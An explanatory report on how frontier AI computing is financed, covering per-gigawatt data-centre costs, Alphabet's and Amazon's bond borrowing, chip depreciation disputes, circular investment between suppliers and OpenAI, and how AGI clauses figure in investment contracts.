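# How frontier AI computing is financed, and how investors judge claims about AGI

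## What AI computing costs and who pays for it

Frontier AI computing consists of the specialised chips on which companies train and run the most capable AI models, and the data centres that house and power those chips. The companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. They buy compute, which means either chips or time on them, in bulk and mostly in advance, before they have the revenue to pay for it. By the first quarter of 2026, investment in data centres, hardware and networking had reached 1.4% of US gross domestic product, double its earlier share, according to *AI data centers*, the research group Epoch AI's collection of data on the build-out.

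### From the customer to the lender

When a law firm pays for an AI subscription, the money goes first to the developer. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, so a good part of the money then goes to whoever owns the chips. The owner may be a cloud giant (the trade press says "hyperscaler"), meaning a very large owner of data centres with other profitable businesses: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) or Meta. Or it may be a neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips, usually bought with borrowed money. Google is both a developer and a cloud giant, so for its own models the developer and the chip owner are the same company.

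The owner uses its share to pay for electricity and upkeep, then pays its lenders, and keeps the rest for its shareholders. The chip maker and the builder collected their money on delivery, perhaps a year or more before the law firm's payment, from the owner's savings or a loan. If customers later pay too little to cover that spending, the owner and its lenders bear the loss before the suppliers do.

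Nvidia receives the largest single share of the capital. In an October 2025 analysis reported in Euro2day's *Berstein*, the brokerage Bernstein put graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) at 39% of the cost of a data centre, networking at about 13%, and mechanical and electrical systems at nearly a third. Nvidia's gross profit alone came to about 29 cents of every dollar spent.

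A supplier with that margin has good reason to help its customers pay, and suppliers do. Large cloud companies and GPU makers hold more than $100 billion of cumulative investments in AI developers and cloud start-ups, which spend the money on chips and computing from those same investors. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed this circular financing in a November 2026 speech quoted at length in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026), arguing that the smaller firms must eventually replace their suppliers' money with revenue from paying customers. Until they do, chip makers are funding some of the demand for their own chips.

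### The terms of finance

Whether a company needs outside money depends on its free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment). When free cash flow is negative, the company must cover the gap by drawing on savings, borrowing or selling new shares.

New shares are equity, or part ownership of the company. Shareholders have no promise of repayment and are paid only after lenders, but they own everything that is left. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, with fixed interest and a repayment date. A convertible note is a loan that its holder may exchange for shares on set terms, and the holder accepts lower interest in return for that option.

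Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay their debts. The safer grades are called investment grade, and they are the only ones that many insurers and pension funds may buy in quantity. Anything lower is junk, and junk borrowers pay higher yields. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, so it rises when the price falls. The spread is the interest a borrower pays above a benchmark rate, measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) put the average US investment-grade spread in the high 70s at the end of November 2026, a little under 0.8 percentage points. Brill manages such bonds at Invesco, a fund company. Traders can also buy a credit default swap, which is insurance against a borrower's default. Its price reflects how risky traders think the borrower is.

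Lenders to AI projects often rely more on a customer's contract than on the borrower. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the service, so a lender can count on the money as long as the customer stays solvent. A special-purpose vehicle is a separate legal entity set up to own particular assets and borrow against them. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes a common arrangement. Several sponsors put equity into a special-purpose vehicle, the vehicle borrows privately to buy or build a data centre, and a large cloud company takes a minority stake and signs a long lease. The lender then has to consider residual value, which is what a chip or building is worth when its lease or loan ends. Larger companies sometimes guarantee that value to get a weaker partner's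 loan approved.

### What one gigawatt costs

The industry measures data centres by the electric power they draw, and one gigawatt (a thousand megawatts) is now a normal size for a large project. In June 2026, Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of capacity would cost $47 billion using Vera Rubin, the Nvidia system due for wide deployment in 2027. 許's *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！伯恩斯坦揭露輝達Vera Rubin天價建置成本* divides this into about $32 billion for 3,557 racks, at about $9.1 million each, and $15 billion for land, buildings, substations and cooling. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* attributes identical numbers to Foxconn, so both articles probably report the same estimate.

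Bernstein's $15 billion covers both power equipment and buildings. Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) reports a finding by the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield that electrical infrastructure averages 21% of development cost before any chips go in. At that share, the gigawatt's cost divides into roughly $32 billion for chips and their racks, $12 billion for land, buildings and cooling, and $3 billion for power equipment. Electricity is a running cost, which Bernstein puts at $1.3 billion a year.

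Other estimates range from about $30 billion to $50 billion. Bernstein's own figure in the autumn of 2025 was $35 billion, for the previous generation of Nvidia racks, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bloomberg's estimate for a site in Abilene, Texas, which Exame also describes, is about $30 billion, including $17.1 billion for chips and servers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2026 that each gigawatt costs $50 billion, as Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote* records. Much of the range is due to differences in chip generation, and some is due to differences in what analysts count as a gigawatt. Bernstein's racks draw 220 kilowatts each and only 0.78 gigawatts in total, so cooling and other overheads must account for the rest, while some analysts mean a full gigawatt for the computers alone.

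To recover $47 billion in five years, roughly the working life of the chips, the owner needs $9.4 billion a year before running costs, or $10.7 billion with electricity. That only repays investors what they put in. If they want a return of 10% a year, the owner needs $12.4 billion a year, or $13.7 billion with electricity. Five years is too short a period for the buildings, though, because they can serve several generations of chips. The table shows how much their longer life changes these figures.

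| Assumption | Needed each year before running costs | With electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Everything repaid in 5 years, no return | $9.4bn | $10.7bn |
| Everything repaid in 5 years, 10% return | $12.4bn | $13.7bn |
| Chips repaid in 5 years, buildings in 30, no return | $6.9bn | $8.2bn |
| Chips repaid in 5 years, buildings in 30, 10% return | $10.0bn | $11.3bn |

Maintenance, property tax and staff add to these costs. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site includes them, along with a charge for capital, and puts the total at about $8.5 billion a year. It assumes the older Nvidia racks and power at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with Bernstein's 15. The total depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. The annual cost is about $13 billion if chips and networking last three years and $7 billion if they last seven, a difference several times the whole electricity bill. The risk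 of lending to a data centre therefore depends mostly on how fast its chips lose value. Bernstein's note gives lenders some reason to worry, because it reports that a Vera Rubin rack does 3.5 times the calculations of the rack it replaces.

Huang, who was selling the equipment, compared these costs with revenue of about $40 billion a year per gigawatt, which would repay his $50 billion site in 15 months before running costs. He seems to have meant sales of AI output rather than rent. A developer would have to use those sales to pay for research, staff and users who don't pay, as well as the data centre, so lenders should not treat the difference between $40 billion and $11 billion as a cushion.

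### The totals for 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent $224 billion on capital expenditure in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). They spent $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and their total for the year could reach $740 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Moody's, the rating agency, has a higher estimate of nearly $785 billion, but it adds Oracle and CoreWeave and counts only Amazon's cloud division, not its warehouses and delivery vans. All of these totals include some spending on things other than AI.

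Profits no longer cover the cost of AI computing. Economists at the Dallas Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, observed in February 2026 that the first wave of spending after 2023 came largely from retained earnings. But by the third quarter, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier.

So the companies borrow, though estimates of how much vary. AI-related borrowers raised at least $200 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in Business Report's *How AI's $3 trillion build-out Is rewriting the rules of debt markets*. In June, Morgan Stanley forecast a worldwide total of about $570 billion for 2026, of which $236 billion had been issued by the end of May, Khaleej Times reported in *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026). The Federal Reserve had counted $680 billion by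 October. That was nearly a third of all investment-grade borrowing by companies outside finance, a share that was less than 6% three years earlier, according to Schroeder (2026) in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*.

The narrowest totals cover only the largest companies' bonds. Brill's figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle add up to about $229 billion for 2026, in dollars and foreign currencies; Microsoft issued none. The estimate for all investment-grade AI-related borrowers is about $368 billion, and including junk bonds and other debt raises it to between $570 billion and $680 billion. Both wider estimates are in EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The Federal Reserve's count, also described there, includes public offerings and Rule 144A deals, which borrowers sell to large institutions without a public registration.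 It excludes Section 4(a)(2) placements, which are loans that a borrower negotiates directly with a few buyers. Special-purpose vehicles often borrow privately, so even the largest of these totals probably misses some of the debt. That total also excludes leases and guarantees, which central banks tally separately.

### Capacity first, revenue later

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in a 2026 letter that the company pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it bills customers for using them. Stocktwits' *Amazon CEO Says Tech Giant Is Going Big On AI* reports that most of the roughly $200 billion Amazon planned to spend in 2026 would earn revenue only in 2027 and 2028, though Jassy said customers had already committed to a substantial portion of it.

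Much can go wrong in the interval, which Moody's divides into stages: the builders finish the structure, the site gets its power, engineers test the systems, the tenant installs its computers, and use climbs to the level in the contract. A building can be complete and have no electricity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that his company owned AI chips it could not switch on because it lacked finished data centres, a remark that Rzeczpospolita's *AI pożera Amerykę. Gigantyczne centra danych potrzebują już własnych elektrowni* repeats. Tenants react by ordering even earlier. In 2026, with only 1.4% of space vacant in the eight largest US markets, they were reserving space that will open in 2028. Idle time is also costly. Huang put the wait between the arrival of equipment and its first useful output at four to five months, about 8% of the equipment's life if it lasts five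 years.

While a company grows this fast, investors cannot tell from its accounts whether it is investing well. Suppose it spends $10 billion in the first year, $20 billion in the second and $40 billion in the third, and each $10 billion brings in $3.5 billion a year for five years, starting the year after it is spent. Every batch is profitable, returning $17.5 billion for each $10 billion spent, yet in the third year the company takes in only $10.5 billion, leaving a gap of $29.5 billion. If each $10 billion brought in only $1.5 billion a year, every batch would lose money, and the third-year gap would be $35.5 billion. In either case, investors see a huge deficit that the managers call temporary, and have to judge it by what customers will want, and how much they will pay, some years from now.

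That judgement depends on two questions, the first of which is when the capability will arrive. Much of the spending makes sense only if models soon do far more paid work than they do today. Some of the spenders expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, though contracts and surveys define it differently. Economists who study asset prices prefer the term transformative AI, meaning AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or on human survival. For a lender, when such AI arrives matters as much as whether it does. Barr made the same point, that AI could vastly improve productivity and investors could still lose money if returns came later or were smaller than they expected. If the gigawatt that must earn $10.7 billion a year for five years earns only half of that in each of its first two years, it has to earn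 $14.3 billion in each of the remaining three, on chips that are by then out of date.

It is also uncertain whether the maker of a capable model can charge for it. When rival products become interchangeable, a process called commoditisation, their price falls towards the cost of supply. If a competitor matches a new model within months and the price halves, the same chips must do twice the work to bring in the same money. The law firm would welcome the lower price, but the developer's lenders would not, even if the technology did everything its makers had promised.

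If a borrower's tenant is a large cloud company on a long lease, the lender can expect the rent to come from advertising or retail profits even if AI disappoints. A lender to a neocloud whose main tenant is a frontier developer has no such second source of income, so it depends on the expected AI capabilities arriving in time and on the developer being able to charge for them.

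## Alphabet and Amazon: paying from profits, then from bonds

For years, Alphabet and Amazon paid for their data centres with cash from their businesses and had plenty left over. During 2026, both began to spend more than they took in and became regular borrowers. Their bonds are among the safest debt in the AI build-out because the companies have large profits from other sources.

### Where the surplus went

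Amazon's operations generate one and a half times as much cash as they did two years ago, but its purchases of property and equipment have more than tripled. The table uses third-quarter results from Amazon (2025) and Amazon (2026).

| Twelve months to September | Operating cash flow | Net purchases of property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $112.7bn | $65.0bn | $47.7bn |
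| 2025 | $130.7bn | $115.9bn | $14.8bn |
| 2026 | $168.3bn | $210.7bn | −$42.4bn |

Most of the latest fall in free cash flow happened in the third quarter. In its second-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of only $7.6 billion for the year to June 2026. In the third quarter it took in about $42.4 billion from operations and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. (The free cash outflow for the year to September happens to be the same as the quarter's operating cash flow.) *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Jassy now expects capital expenditure of $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. Some of that is for robots and satellites.

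In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet had negative free cash flow for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. The outflow was $5.9 billion, and it grew to $9.1 billion in the third quarter. Operations brought in $42.3 billion that quarter, but capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

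Alphabet's operating cash flow fell 13% even though operating income rose 30%, partly because of an unusual $5.2 billion payment for an old European Commission fine. Without that payment, the shortfall would have been $3.9 billion. Alphabet has also begun to sell its own AI chips, called TPUs, as complete systems, which it has to build before customers pay. Its inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months.

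The spending itself is set to continue. Alphabet plans capital expenditure of $195 billion to $205 billion for 2026, which leaves $63 billion to $73 billion for the fourth quarter. If operations bring in $42 billion again, capital expenditure will exceed that by $21 billion to $31 billion. Analysts expect free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

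In response to these results, Alphabet's shares fell about 10% in after-hours trading and Amazon's fell 7%, though Alphabet had also missed forecasts for advertising revenue. Microsoft, which reported on the same day as Alphabet, had positive free cash flow that beat expectations, and its shares rose more than 5%, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*.

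### Borrowing at home and abroad

By the end of November, Amazon had sold $63 billion of dollar bonds in 2026 and the equivalent of about $36 billion in other currencies, by Brill's count. Alphabet had sold $45 billion in dollars and about $35 billion in other currencies. Other currencies therefore made up about 36% of Amazon's bond sales and about 44% of Alphabet's.

In the third quarter, Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion by gradually selling new shares on the stock exchange, together more than four times the quarter's shortfall. It bought back no shares. Selling stock helps bondholders because they are paid before shareholders.

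Many of the bonds last far longer than the equipment they help to buy. In November 2025 Amazon sold 40-year dollar bonds yielding 85 basis points more than US Treasury bonds, and in February 2026 Alphabet paid 95 basis points more than Treasuries for the same maturity. Alphabet then sold bonds in Swiss francs and sterling, including £1 billion of 100-year bonds that yielded roughly 6%, about 120 basis points more than British government debt.

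Very little of a 100-year bond's value comes from the final repayment. At 6%, a pound due in 100 years is worth about a third of a penny today, and the first 50 years of interest account for about 95% of the bond's value. The natural buyers are British pension funds and life insurers, which owe pensions for decades and want fixed income to match. They need Alphabet to stay profitable through many generations of chips, whether or not the ones it is buying now pay off.

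Companies sell bonds abroad mainly because any one group of lenders will hold only so much of one company's debt. Suppose an American insurer has $50 billion of bonds and a rule against putting more than 1% with a single borrower. Once it holds $500 million of Amazon's debt, it cannot buy more, whatever the yield. Amazon can offer higher yields to the investors who still have room, or it can find investors in Frankfurt or Zurich who own none of its bonds. Issuing a lot of debt at home would also push down the price of its existing dollar bonds, which would raise the cost of the next issue.

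Low foreign interest rates are a weaker reason to borrow abroad than they appear. A company that borrows Swiss francs to pay American builders normally fixes the exchange rate for its repayments in advance, and the cost of doing so cancels most of the difference between Swiss and American rates. The company gains mainly when local investors accept a smaller spread than American investors would. Alphabet and Amazon also earn euros and pounds, which they can use to pay some of the interest on bonds in those currencies.

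### What stands behind the bonds

Alphabet's notes are senior unsecured debt, so their holders have a claim on the whole company rather than on particular buildings or chips. Advertising is therefore the main source of repayment. In the third quarter, Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, had operating income of $39.2 billion, while the cloud division had $11.1 billion. If Alphabet pays an average of 5% on the $80 billion it borrowed in 2026, the interest is $4 billion a year, or about nine days of Google Services' operating income.

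Most of Amazon's operating income comes from its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which earned $17.8 billion in the quarter. Its two retail segments, which include advertising, earned a combined $10.3 billion. AWS was already a large business before the AI boom, and it earned $10.4 billion in the third quarter of 2024. A lender who ignored AWS's growth since then would still count over $20 billion of operating income a quarter, against interest of perhaps $5 billion a year on the bonds Amazon sold in 2026. Net income is a worse guide to Amazon's ability to pay that interest. The second-quarter figure of $62.6 billion included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mostly on Amazon's stake in Anthropic, and such gains bring in no cash until Amazon sells.

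AI could damage search advertising, the business that is supposed to protect Alphabet's lenders if AI fails. Alphabet's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, attributed an unexpectedly sharp slowdown in search advertising to greater use of AI Mode, a chatbot version of the search engine in which Google is still experimenting with ads. Clicks on ads in Google's search engine and on its other sites rose 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Search revenue still grew 12%, so lenders have nothing to fear yet, but people's search habits could change over the life of a 40-year bond.

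### How depreciation spreads the cost

When a company buys chips, it pays for them at once but spreads the deduction from its profits over their useful life, the number of years it expects to use them. The yearly deduction is called depreciation. A company that buys $60 billion of chips deducts $10 billion a year if it assumes a useful life of six years, or $15 billion a year if it assumes four.

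Suppose those chips bring in $25 billion a year after running costs. The company reports a profit of $15 billion a year if it assumes the chips will last six years, and $10 billion if it assumes four. The cash is the same either way. If the chips become worthless after four years, they have brought in $100 billion and the true profit is $40 billion. A company that assumed six years has by then reported $60 billion of profit and still values the chips at $20 billion on its books. It must write off that $20 billion as a single loss, which corrects the profit it overstated during those four years.

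The effect is largest while a company's spending is growing. If Alphabet spent 60% of its planned $200 billion on servers, or $120 billion, and bought the same amount every year, first-year depreciation would be $20 billion with six-year lives and $30 billion with four-year lives. By the fourth year, with four batches in use, the difference would be $40 billion a year. It would then shrink to zero by the sixth year, because the oldest batches would already be fully depreciated under the four-year assumption. If spending kept rising, the difference would not disappear, and profits would continue to depend on the assumption.

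Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter, while its depreciation was $8.4 billion, up 49% from a year earlier. If it kept spending at that rate, quarterly depreciation would eventually reach $51.4 billion too, whatever useful lives it assigned to the assets. That is more than its operating income before depreciation, which was about $49 billion, so it would eliminate the operating profit at today's earnings. The investment pays off only if it raises those earnings substantially.

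### How long the chips keep their value

In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, made the best-known accusation that the big cloud companies were overstating their profits. He argued on X that they were assuming their equipment would last too long, given that Nvidia brought out new chips every two or three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 this would inflate Oracle's profits by about 27% and Meta's by about 21%. Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares, so he stood to gain if others agreed.

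The companies had lengthened the periods over which they depreciate servers. Alphabet went from four years to six in 2023, which cut that year's depreciation by $3.9 billion. Amazon moved from four years to five in 2022 and to six in 2024. Meta adopted five and a half years at the start of 2025 and expected to save $2.9 billion of depreciation that year. But in January 2025 Amazon cut the life of some of its servers and networking equipment to five years, because AI was speeding up the development of new technology. It expected the change to lower its operating income by about $0.7 billion. Meta and Amazon were buying similar machines but moved their estimates in opposite directions, so an accountant could defend either figure.

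Nvidia replied to Burry in a memo to analysts, arguing that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that owners still use its A100 chips, launched in 2020, heavily and profitably. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so. Google's head of AI infrastructure, Amin Vahdat, offered similar evidence from a buyer's side, saying that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use. Burry answered that a machine can be in use without being worth much, as when an airline keeps an old plane for the busiest weeks of the year.

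Rents are a better test than use because they show what customers will pay for an old chip when newer ones exist. Rents for Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, fell by more than half from their 2023 peak, which supported Burry's argument. But they later rose. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the price of a one-year H100 contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At the higher price, a chip that cost its owner roughly $30,000 earns about $20,600 a year if someone rents it every hour. The H100 was therefore still earning much more than its electricity cost three or four years after its launch, which is hard to reconcile with a useful life of two or three years.

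But that recovery happened during a shortage. When customers cannot get enough computing, they will rent almost anything, so the price of old chips reflects how scarce new ones are. If supply were plentiful, customers would pay according to how many calculations the equipment does. By Bernstein's figure, a Vera Rubin rack does 3.5 times as many calculations as the rack it replaces, so the older rack would then rent for at most 29% as much. Owners might also switch off working chips early, because a site with a fixed supply of electricity can earn more by using that power for newer equipment. The evidence so far supports useful lives of at least four or five years while demand exceeds supply. Six years is plausible, but it assumes that the shortage lasts or that owners can rent out old chips for lower-priced work.

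### How safe the lenders are

Burry's argument matters less to bondholders than to shareholders. Credit analysts usually compare debt with EBITDA, or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (the equivalent of depreciation for assets such as patents). EBITDA leaves out depreciation, so assumptions about how long assets last can't inflate it. The borrowing looks moderate by this measure. Between the end of 2024 and late 2026, the large cloud companies' debt rose by $365 billion and their yearly EBITDA by $323 billion, according to Brill, whose firm may own some of the bonds. The companies could in principle repay the extra debt with little more than one year of the extra EBITDA.

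Alphabet also held $265.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Amazon's net debt, including leases, was $157.7 billion, less than its operations generate in a year. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Amazon (Q3 Results)*, which gives this figure, describes the borrowing as something to monitor rather than worry about. Much of the spending is also optional, and Amazon would have closed its twelve-month gap by buying 20% less.

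That last defence depends on how free a company is to stop. Alphabet has already signed $924.4 billion of purchase commitments for items such as chips, servers, electricity and video rights. That is more than four and a half times its planned capital expenditure for 2026, although the payments will be spread over many years. It has also signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have not yet started. If its customers can pay, Alphabet can offset these commitments with $567.7 billion of contracted future revenue, nearly all of it in the cloud division.

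EBITDA can also mislead, because it counts what the chips earn but not the cost of replacing them. That omission matters much more when assets last five years than when they last 30. A company can have excellent EBITDA and still have no cash to repay lenders, because it must keep buying new equipment to go on earning. In Brill's own forecast, the large cloud companies' combined free cash flow falls to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turns positive only by 2029. The same forecast has EBITDA growing 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, more than doubling. If it grew 15% a year instead, it would be about 30% lower in 2029, and the companies would have to borrow for longer or build less.

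Even so, default by Alphabet or Amazon is a remote risk. Their lenders are more likely to lose money because the bonds fall in price. If the yield on a 40-year bond rises by half a percentage point, whether because investors have tired of AI debt or for another reason, the bond loses about 8% of its value, roughly a year and a half of interest. An insurer that holds the bond until it matures can ignore the fall, but a fund may have to sell at the lower price to repay clients who withdraw their money.

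Alphabet has also taken on some of the risk of weaker borrowers. Its guarantees and similar promises covering data centres and power equipment for other companies come to $98.5 billion, and it has to pay if the tenants fail to. Those tenants are most likely to fail if demand for AI disappoints, so Alphabet could have to pay their bills while its own cloud customers are cutting back.

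## OpenAI and Oracle: investment by suppliers and borrowing for one customer

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has no large profitable business to fund its spending. By December 2026 it had promised to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, while its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. It has covered its losses so far by selling shares, many of them to the companies that supply its chips and computing. Oracle, a database company that also rents out AI computing, has borrowed heavily to serve OpenAI. Oracle's lenders therefore depend on OpenAI's ability to keep finding money, even though they have not lent to OpenAI themselves.

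### The $122 billion round

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that investors would put in $110 billion. By the time the round closed at the end of March, they had committed $122 billion, according to Verdict (2026). The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money and $852 billion after it. Jacobs's *OpenAI lands record $110 billion investment backed by Nvidia, Amazon, and SoftBank* describes how the largest investors would pay, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026) lists what OpenAI agreed to buy.

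| Investor | Committed | Payment | OpenAI's purchases from the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50bn | $15bn by 31 March, $35bn on conditions | $100bn of cloud services over eight years, on top of an earlier $38bn |
| Nvidia | $30bn | Three instalments | 5 gigawatts of capacity on Vera Rubin systems |
| SoftBank (a Japanese investment group) | $30bn | Three instalments | None announced with the round |
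| Others, including Microsoft, fund managers and individuals | $12bn | Not disclosed | $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services, agreed in October 2025 |

If the instalments were equal and the smaller investors paid upfront, OpenAI received about $47 billion at the start, or 39% of the total. It needed the money because the cost of running its models had quadrupled in 2025, and it had just added $111 billion to its forecast of the cash it would use by 2030, bringing the forecast to $665 billion. The full round, the largest private fundraising on record, was only slightly larger than that increase.

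Amazon's $35 billion came with the most conditions. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) includes the commitment letter, with several definitions blacked out. Amazon could buy the shares at any time. It had to buy all of them if OpenAI gave notice of a stock-market listing, or within five business days of learning of a "Mandatory Funding Event", a term whose definition Amazon withheld. The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028, or earlier if the two companies ended their commercial collaboration, and Amazon did not have to pay if OpenAI was in bankruptcy proceedings.

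Money on such terms can fund a healthy company's growth but not a rescue, so a lender working out what would happen if OpenAI ran short of cash should have counted the $35 billion as zero. *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026) reported that Amazon paid early, sending $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the other $21.3 billion soon afterwards. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not disclose which milestones had triggered the payments.

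Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI shrank before the companies signed anything binding. In late 2025 Nvidia discussed investing up to $100 billion, in steps of $10 billion, to help OpenAI buy its chips, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI faces a make-or-break year in 2026*. Huang later called the plan "never a commitment", Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's plans were just as tentative at the time. It had signed letters of intent for 30 gigawatts of capacity costing about $1.4 trillion, nearly twice its current commitments. Announcements from either company are therefore poor evidence of actual spending.

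### Ten dollars out, ten dollars back

Circular financing can cost a supplier less than it appears to. Suppose a chip maker pays $10 for new shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends the $10 on chips that cost $3 to make. The chip maker has in effect swapped those chips for a stake in its customer, and its cash has fallen by only $3. It reports $10 of revenue and $7 of profit, and lists the shares as a $10 asset. If the shares become worthless, it writes off the $10, which cancels the $7 profit and leaves it $3 worse off.

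In OpenAI's funding round, the orders were much larger than the investments. Amazon's $50 billion investment is 36% of the $138 billion that OpenAI has agreed to spend on Amazon's cloud. Using Bernstein's figure of $32 billion per gigawatt for chips and racks, five gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems would cost about $160 billion, more than five times Nvidia's investment. OpenAI has to find the rest from customers or other investors. But the investments come early, while the orders are spread over years. Spread evenly over eight years, the $138 billion is about $17 billion a year, so Amazon's cash could cover nearly three years of OpenAI's payments to Amazon. During that time, outsiders would learn little from the payments about whether OpenAI can pay from its own revenue.

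Defenders argue that the arrangement gives supplier and customer a shared interest. A chip maker that owns part of OpenAI has a reason to deliver on time and to lend it engineers, and it probably knows more than any bank about whether OpenAI is using the chips well. It can also take more risk than a bank. A bank that lends $10 loses $10 if the borrower fails, whereas a supplier that finances $10 of chips it could not otherwise have sold loses only the $3 it cost to make them. Manufacturers of other expensive equipment have long financed their customers for similar reasons.

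Critics object that circular deals inflate apparent demand. Whether they do depends on whether the supplier could have sold the chips to someone else. If it had spare stock, its investment created a sale that would not otherwise have happened, and an outsider who took the $10 of revenue as a sign of demand would be misled. In a shortage, the supplier could have sold the same chips to another buyer for $10 in cash, so the deal does not raise its revenue, but it has risked the full $10 on its customer rather than $3. Nvidia and Amazon have been selling during a shortage, which weakens the objection for now, although OpenAI's subsidised orders are part of the reason chips are scarce.

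A more serious objection is that these deals expose a supplier to several losses at once. In early 2026 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for 45% of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI and receives a share of its revenue. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose a customer, an investment and a source of income. Amazon would lose its $50 billion stake just as OpenAI stopped renting Amazon's computers. Both companies could survive this because they have other profits.

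The risk is greater when another company borrows to buy the supplier's equipment and rents it to the customer. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 in OpenAI, which uses it to pay the first year's rent on a five-year contract with Oracle. Relying on that contract, Oracle borrows $35 to buy Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI can't pay the second year's rent, Nvidia loses its $10 stake but keeps the $35 from the sale, while Oracle and its lenders are left with used chips and most of the debt.

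### AGI in the contracts

The Information and the Financial Times reported that Amazon's $35 billion depended on OpenAI either listing its shares or achieving AGI. Neither Amazon nor OpenAI has confirmed this. On the day of the deal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," according to GeekWire. This is compatible with the reports, because he was ruling out contracts that end when AGI arrives, and the reported condition would trigger a payment.

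Amazon may have paid without a listing because it chose to buy, which is a simpler explanation than OpenAI having met an AGI condition. The letter fixed the price at about $688 a share in February, and by the autumn other investors were accepting a valuation 47% higher. An event that made the purchase mandatory would normally have required Amazon to buy all the shares within days, but Amazon paid in two parts. This timing is not conclusive, because the letter allowed partial purchases if the law permitted Amazon to buy only some of the shares. Even if such an event occurred, it could have been something more ordinary than AGI.

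In Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, by contrast, AGI would have taken rights away from the investor. The companies have changed these terms repeatedly.

| Version | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What changes when it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence does not cover the AGI system |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | OpenAI stops sharing revenue with Microsoft |
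| April 2026 | Nobody needs to | Revenue sharing continues to 2030, up to a cap |

The early version let the party that stood to gain from the decision make it. Press reports have put OpenAI's revenue share at 20%, which would be worth $10 billion a year at its current revenue. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had privately agreed to define AGI as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. Profit would have been easier to measure than intelligence, but it has little to do with what most researchers mean by AGI.

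The terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025 reduced the conflict of interest by adding the expert panel, but they did not make the date easier to predict. To value Microsoft's revenue share, a lender would have had to forecast both technical progress and how the panel would interpret it.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated that their definition of AGI and their process for recognising it were unchanged. Two months later, they agreed that payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Willison (2026), who traced the AGI clause through its versions, interpreted this change as the end of the clause. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud company.

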